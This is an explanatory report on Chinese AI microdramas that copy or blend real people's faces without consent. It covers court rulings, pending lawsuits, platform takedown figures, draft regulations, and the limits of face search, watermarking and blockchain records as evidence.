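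AI tools may not need a photograph to reproduce a star's face. The Paper tried several AI image tools and got highly recognisable celebrities by typing only their names, Legal Daily reported. In July, viewers of one AI drama noticed a character who repeatedly began to look and sound like the actress Yu Shuxin. Hongguo said it had dealt with the material under its rules. The producer may have copied her deliberately, but the intermittent resemblance could also come from a model drifting towards a face common in its training data.

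Some of the faces may come from photographs that people uploaded for another purpose. Two viewers who thought they saw themselves in AI dramas told the Beijing Daily that they had once uploaded photographs to AI retouching or dressing-up apps. Neither knew whether anyone had reused the pictures, and so many people use these apps that the uploads are weak evidence of where the faces came from.

Recruiters can also collect faces. When a reporter from the same newspaper expressed interest in licensing a face, recruiters tended to ask first for a photograph without make-up, marked "likeness authorisation". This gives the recruiter a clear portrait with a note that looks like consent, though the applicant has no contract and no fee.

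### Whether anyone can recognise the person

Chinese courts ask whether people can identify a particular person in the character, even if the face doesn't match exactly. In a case about an AI face-swapped drama, the Beijing Internet Court said recognition by the general public or a specific group was enough, according to Legal Daily.

The Supreme People's Court adopted the recognisability test in an opinion on AI disputes in September 2026. Under the opinion, anyone who generates a recognisable digital likeness of a person without consent and uses or publishes it infringes personality rights, such as those over name and portrait. People's Daily Online reports that the opinion also protects the interests of the dead, and Zhejiang Daily's *AI短剧“盗脸”病，及早治* (2026) reports that it deals with imitated voices.

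The phrase "a specific group" matters a great deal to ordinary people, because if courts required everyone to know the person portrayed, only celebrities would have the portrait right. Baicai is known to his followers but not to the general public. One of the viewers who had used a photo app said friends all agreed that the AI character looked like the viewer from every angle, and those friends could testify to the likeness.

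Evidence of whom a character depicts can go beyond the face. Zheng Wei, the lawyer cited earlier on contracts, told the Beijing Daily that it can include voice, role, publicity, viewers' comments and the source of the material. Costumes can also help. The people who complained about *The Peach Blossom Hairpin* said it had copied their outfits and make-up, and a distinctive hairstyle may help trace a character to one photograph even after the producer has changed the nose.

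November's dispute concerned *梦回红楼*, an AI drama whose characters resembled 17 actors from the 1987 television version of *Dream of the Red Chamber*. Zhang Li, who played Xue Baochai in that series, said she had never given permission. Viewers could identify her largely by the role. Those who grew up with the series will think of Zhang when they see a face slightly like hers on Xue Baochai, but they might not notice the same face in an office romance. The drama went offline on the evening of 12 November, after the complaint had become a leading topic on social media.

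With hundreds of thousands of dramas and 1.4 billion people, some invented faces are bound to resemble real people by accident. Accusing a producer can also be risky. An actress in Beijing reported an AI comic drama, saying its lead closely matched her photo shoot. The producer denied copying her and took her to court, according to 华龙网's *北漂女演员身陷AI融脸"罗生门"* (2026).

### Face data behind an unrecognisable face

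People in the source photographs may still have a claim over their personal information even if a producer fuses a face so thoroughly that nobody recognises it. The Beijing Internet Court drew this distinction on 20 June 2024 in two judgments about a face-swapping app.

The plaintiffs, surnamed Liao and Wu, were models who made short videos about traditional Chinese aesthetics. The app's operator turned the videos into templates, replacing the models' faces so that users could insert their own. The clothes, hairstyles, movements, lighting and camera work stayed the same, according to World IP Review's *China courts and AI face off*.

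The court rejected the portrait claim because the models were no longer recognisable. But the operator had breached their rights over personal information by processing videos containing their faces without consent when it made the templates. The operator was liable even though it had hired another company to do the face-swapping, according to a summary by the law firm Taylor Wessing (2024).

The same reasoning should apply to a producer who collects ten portraits from social media and blends them. Processing the portraits is the breach, whether or not the finished character looks like anyone.

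Unauthorized use is much harder to prove when a face has been blended with others. Liao and Wu could show their own videos beside templates with the same gestures and camera movements. Someone whose eyebrows were used for an AI-generated general would probably never suspect it, and would need the producer's files to prove it. More people could bring a data claim than a portrait claim, but few of them are likely to find out that they can.

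### The "pretty journalist" ruling

On 23 March 2026 the Beijing Internet Court published details of a case in which it ruled for an actress against two companies. The judge, Zhao Qi, later explained the case to China Daily (Cao (2026), *Face-off over AI dramas' illegal use of personality rights*). Legal Daily describes what is almost certainly the same case and names the actress as Dilraba Dilmurat, one of China's best-known stars.

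The actress found her face on a character in a 90-minute drama. Viewers believed she had taken part, and they discussed it online. She sued both the company that produced the drama and the company that ran a platform showing it.

The producer said the likeness was a coincidence. It told the court that it had used prompts such as "pretty journalist", without referring to the actress, and that a resemblance was "statistically probable". It had removed the segment quickly after she complained, and it argued that she had suffered no harm. The streaming company said it had bought the distribution rights lawfully and had no role in creating the content.

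The court asked the companies to show how they had made the character, but they couldn't, and blamed technical and account problems. Zhao Qi held that small differences from the real face don't excuse a producer if the public can recognise the person and she hasn't consented. The platform was liable too, because it had failed to review the drama and prevent the infringement. Both companies had to apologise on their video platforms and pay compensation.

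A vague prompt can produce a star's likeness by accident, so the coincidence defence could be true. A producer who relies on it needs to keep the prompts, reference pictures and rejected versions. Even these records might not be enough, because the judge's test is whether the star is recognisable and gave permission, not what the producer typed.

A less famous plaintiff would have a harder time against the same defence. A model has probably been trained on thousands of pictures of a star, whereas a generated face's resemblance to a bank clerk is more plausibly due to chance. The clerk would want more specific evidence, such as a matching mole or the same collar folds as in a particular photograph.

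The photographer who took the original picture may be able to help a person whose face has been copied by claiming copyright. A copyright claim concerns the copying of creative work, so it doesn't depend on viewers recognising the model. In March an AI fantasy drama with more than 23 million views was taken down after a model surnamed Ma and a photographer complained that it had copied Ma's likeness and a make-up style the photographer had designed. They reached a settlement covering both portrait rights and copyright.

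### Cases still in court

The Guangzhou Internet Court has heard roughly 700 cases in three years over the unauthorised use of people's likenesses, according to The Next Web. The period began well before AI microdramas took off, so many of these cases must concern other uses, such as advertisements or face-swapping apps.

Xu Fang, the 21-year-old Shanghai model who refuses to license his face, is suing a fashion brand that he says put his face on products he never modelled. He has an advantage over Li in knowing whom to sue, because a brand advertises under its own name. As a working model, he can also show what clients normally pay him. The court has not yet decided whether the face is his.

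In the most closely watched case, the actress Zhao Liying has sued the company that operates Hongguo, the ByteDance company that owns it, and an individual surnamed Shi. She says dramas on Hongguo used her features through face-swapping and face fusion, and put her portrait on their covers to attract viewers. A court in Beijing's Mentougou district heard the case online on 10 November and hadn't ruled by the middle of the month, according to 21世纪经济报道's *艺人起诉短剧平台维权，AI换脸侵权乱象频发* (2026).

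The covers may be her strongest point against the platform. A reviewer could miss a few borrowed features in episode 60, but every viewer sees the cover first. People's Daily Online argues that a platform should have to take more care when it selects dramas, displays covers, promotes titles through its algorithm or shares the revenue. If the court agrees, Hongguo will struggle to present itself as just a site where other people upload videos.

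### What the takedown figures count

ByteDance and the broadcasting regulator have published large numbers, which measure different things:

| Source of the figure | What it counts | Number | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hongguo | Dramas penalised after a check for misused material | 670 | To early April |
| ByteDance | Videos with unauthorised AI copies of faces or voices | Over 85,000 | To July |
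| Broadcasting regulator | Microdramas removed for violations of any kind | 68,000 | To mid-September |
| Hongguo | Works suspected of infringing portrait rights | 43,992 | To October |

Hongguo penalised the 670 works after checking 15,000, according to 新民周刊 (2026), a rate of about 4.5%. Cao describes all 670 as suspected of using faces without consent, but 新民周刊 describes the check as covering misused material, which could include more than faces. Hongguo also removed 1,718 comic dramas in the first quarter for general violations of its rules.

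ByteDance's 85,000 videos would amount to 850 dramas if they were all episodes of 100-part series, but the total probably includes many single clips. The regulator's figure of 68,000, reported in *China strengthens oversight as AI fuels micro-drama boom* (Cui, 2026), covers vulgar and harmful content and copyright violations, so it doesn't measure face theft.

Hongguo's later figure is the most informative. Zhejiang Daily reported that it includes works the platform blocked, removed or made producers correct, and that Hongguo says it stopped 99% of them before anyone complained. The high total is believable, given how often platforms had sent back Tan Runhua's projects. But the works were only suspected of using faces without permission, and some of the faces may not have been copied from anyone.

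The remaining 1% is about 440 works that Hongguo dealt with later. Neither figure includes dramas that nobody caught, such as one that copies the face of a stranger who never watches it, so the percentage could stay at 99 however many of these there were. Checks before release should work much better for stars, because a platform can collect their faces in advance for comparison.

### Rules on digital humans and face fusion

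On 3 April 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules on "digital virtual humans". The draft would ban offering a digital human that identifies a particular person without that person's consent, and using a digital human to degrade somebody, 潮新闻 reported. Companies would also need separate consent before processing the personal data behind a digital human, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China opened consultation on draft Administrative Measures*.

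The consultation closed on 6 May. The regulator doesn't appear to have issued a final version of the rules by early December, so they don't yet bind producers, although the Civil Code and the data law already prohibit much of the same conduct.

It is also debatable whether the rules would cover a drama character. The draft defines a digital human as a virtual figure that simulates human appearance and has features such as a voice, behaviour, personality or the ability to interact. A character in a microdrama fits that description. But the rules apply to information services that companies provide through digital humans, which sounds more like a virtual shop assistant. 黄春林's guide for retailers, *数字虚拟人新规解读和对零售行业的主要影响及合规建议* (2026), includes digital humans that only present information and can't interact. On that reading, an AI salesperson made from a licensed face would certainly count, and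 a drama character might.

The broadcasting regulator discussed face fusion with the industry at a meeting on 2 September. Participants agreed that any fusion of faces or voices needs clear permission from the people concerned, according to 证券时报's *AI微短剧“融像”“融声”知识产权与人格权益保护座谈会召开* (2026). A producer who blends the faces of ten strangers would therefore need permission from all ten, which would remove most of the reason for blending them.

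The participants also agreed that judging an infringement should take into account the character as a whole, the setting, the producer's intent and whether the platform carried out the necessary checks. This test is looser than the first principle, since a blend made without permission might still pass if it doesn't resemble anyone. They wanted platforms and studios to manage permissions before production, use both software and human reviewers during it, and keep traceable records afterwards. These agreed principles are not law, but platforms can use them to see what the regulator will ask about.

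Officials have become more demanding since September's call for platforms to enforce the permission rules. On 5 November, an official said that human reviewers must check everything before it airs and promised tougher action against unauthorised likenesses, according to Xinhua's *广电总局重申* (2026).

Having people review every microdrama is more feasible than it sounds. Producers released about 1,770 a day in the first eight months of the year. If each lasted 100 minutes, about 370 people watching for eight hours a day could see every one once. More reviewers would be needed if several platforms checked the same title, but ByteDance could certainly afford its share. Reviewers would still miss copies of faces they didn't know, such as Baicai's, though they would recognise Zhao Liying at once.

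For unknown people, reviewers would do better to ask for a licence for each real face and the generation records for each invented one. A dishonest studio could forge both, but a forged licence with a name on it would still give the victim and the police more information than an anonymous picture.

The regulator announced another campaign on 1 December, with eight measures that include better content review and tougher penalties (Lu and Jiang, 2026, *China tightens micro-drama oversight, targeting vulgar content and addictive viewing*). Most of the campaign concerns formulaic plots, minors and addictive viewing. None of the eight headings mentions likenesses, so the campaign's effect on the use of faces without permission will depend on how platforms carry out the reviews.

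### What monitoring, fingerprints and blockchain records can prove

Face-licensing platforms promise sellers that technology will find and document misuse. Each tool does part of that job:

| Tool | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Face search | That a face in a video resembles the seller's | Where the producer got the face, or whether the use was licensed |
| File hash | That someone has an exact copy of a file | That a generated character came from the file |
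| Invisible watermark | Which copy of a picture leaked, if each buyer's is different | Much about a new video, unless the mark survives generation |
| Blockchain record | That a file or licence existed by a certain date | That the pictured person agreed, or that a producer obeyed the licence |

Face search is the only method that can discover a misuse nobody has reported. The software needs access to the videos, which is difficult if a drama appears only inside an app, and it has to compare each seller with a huge number of strangers. If it wrongly matched two different people once in a million comparisons, checking one seller against ten million faces would produce about ten false matches, and checking ActID's 3,300 verified users would produce about 33,000. Somebody has to review each match and find out whether a licence exists.

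Face fusion makes the search harder. Face-recognition scores depend on the angle between two faces' vectors. In a simplified case where a producer blends *n* unrelated faces equally and the result's vector is the average of theirs, its similarity to each original face would be 1/√*n*, or 0.71 for two people, 0.5 for four and 0.33 for nine. A search that reports everything above 0.6 would find the two-person blend but miss the others. A lower limit would find more blends but also return many more unrelated people. Real blends won't follow the formula exactly, but the trade-off remains.

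Liu Xiao of ActID was more optimistic. He told the Beijing Daily that investigators can trace whether a producer used a particular face as source material, even in a fused character, as well as asking whether the public recognises someone. Investigators can do this tracing if they have the producer's project files or the video service's upload records, but the finished video alone will usually show only a resemblance.

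A fingerprint is more useful against a leak. If ActID sold the same portrait to three producers and marked each copy differently, the mark on a stolen copy found on a trading site would point to the producer that received it. Fingerprinting would not help Li or Baicai, whose pictures were public and unmarked.

Blockchain records can stop a platform or producer from quietly changing the date or terms of a licence. But if someone uploads a stranger's photographs and signs as that person, the blockchain will preserve the false consent. An influencer can often prove when a picture existed without a blockchain, because the original post has a date.

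The best evidence of copying is usually in the records of the producer and the video service. Zheng Wei recommends that platforms preserve such records after a complaint and check for other works from the same source. Victims could then ask a court to compare the uploaded reference pictures with pictures of themselves. This would help people who have never heard of a face-licensing platform, as long as the service still has the records and the producer didn't generate the character on its own computer.
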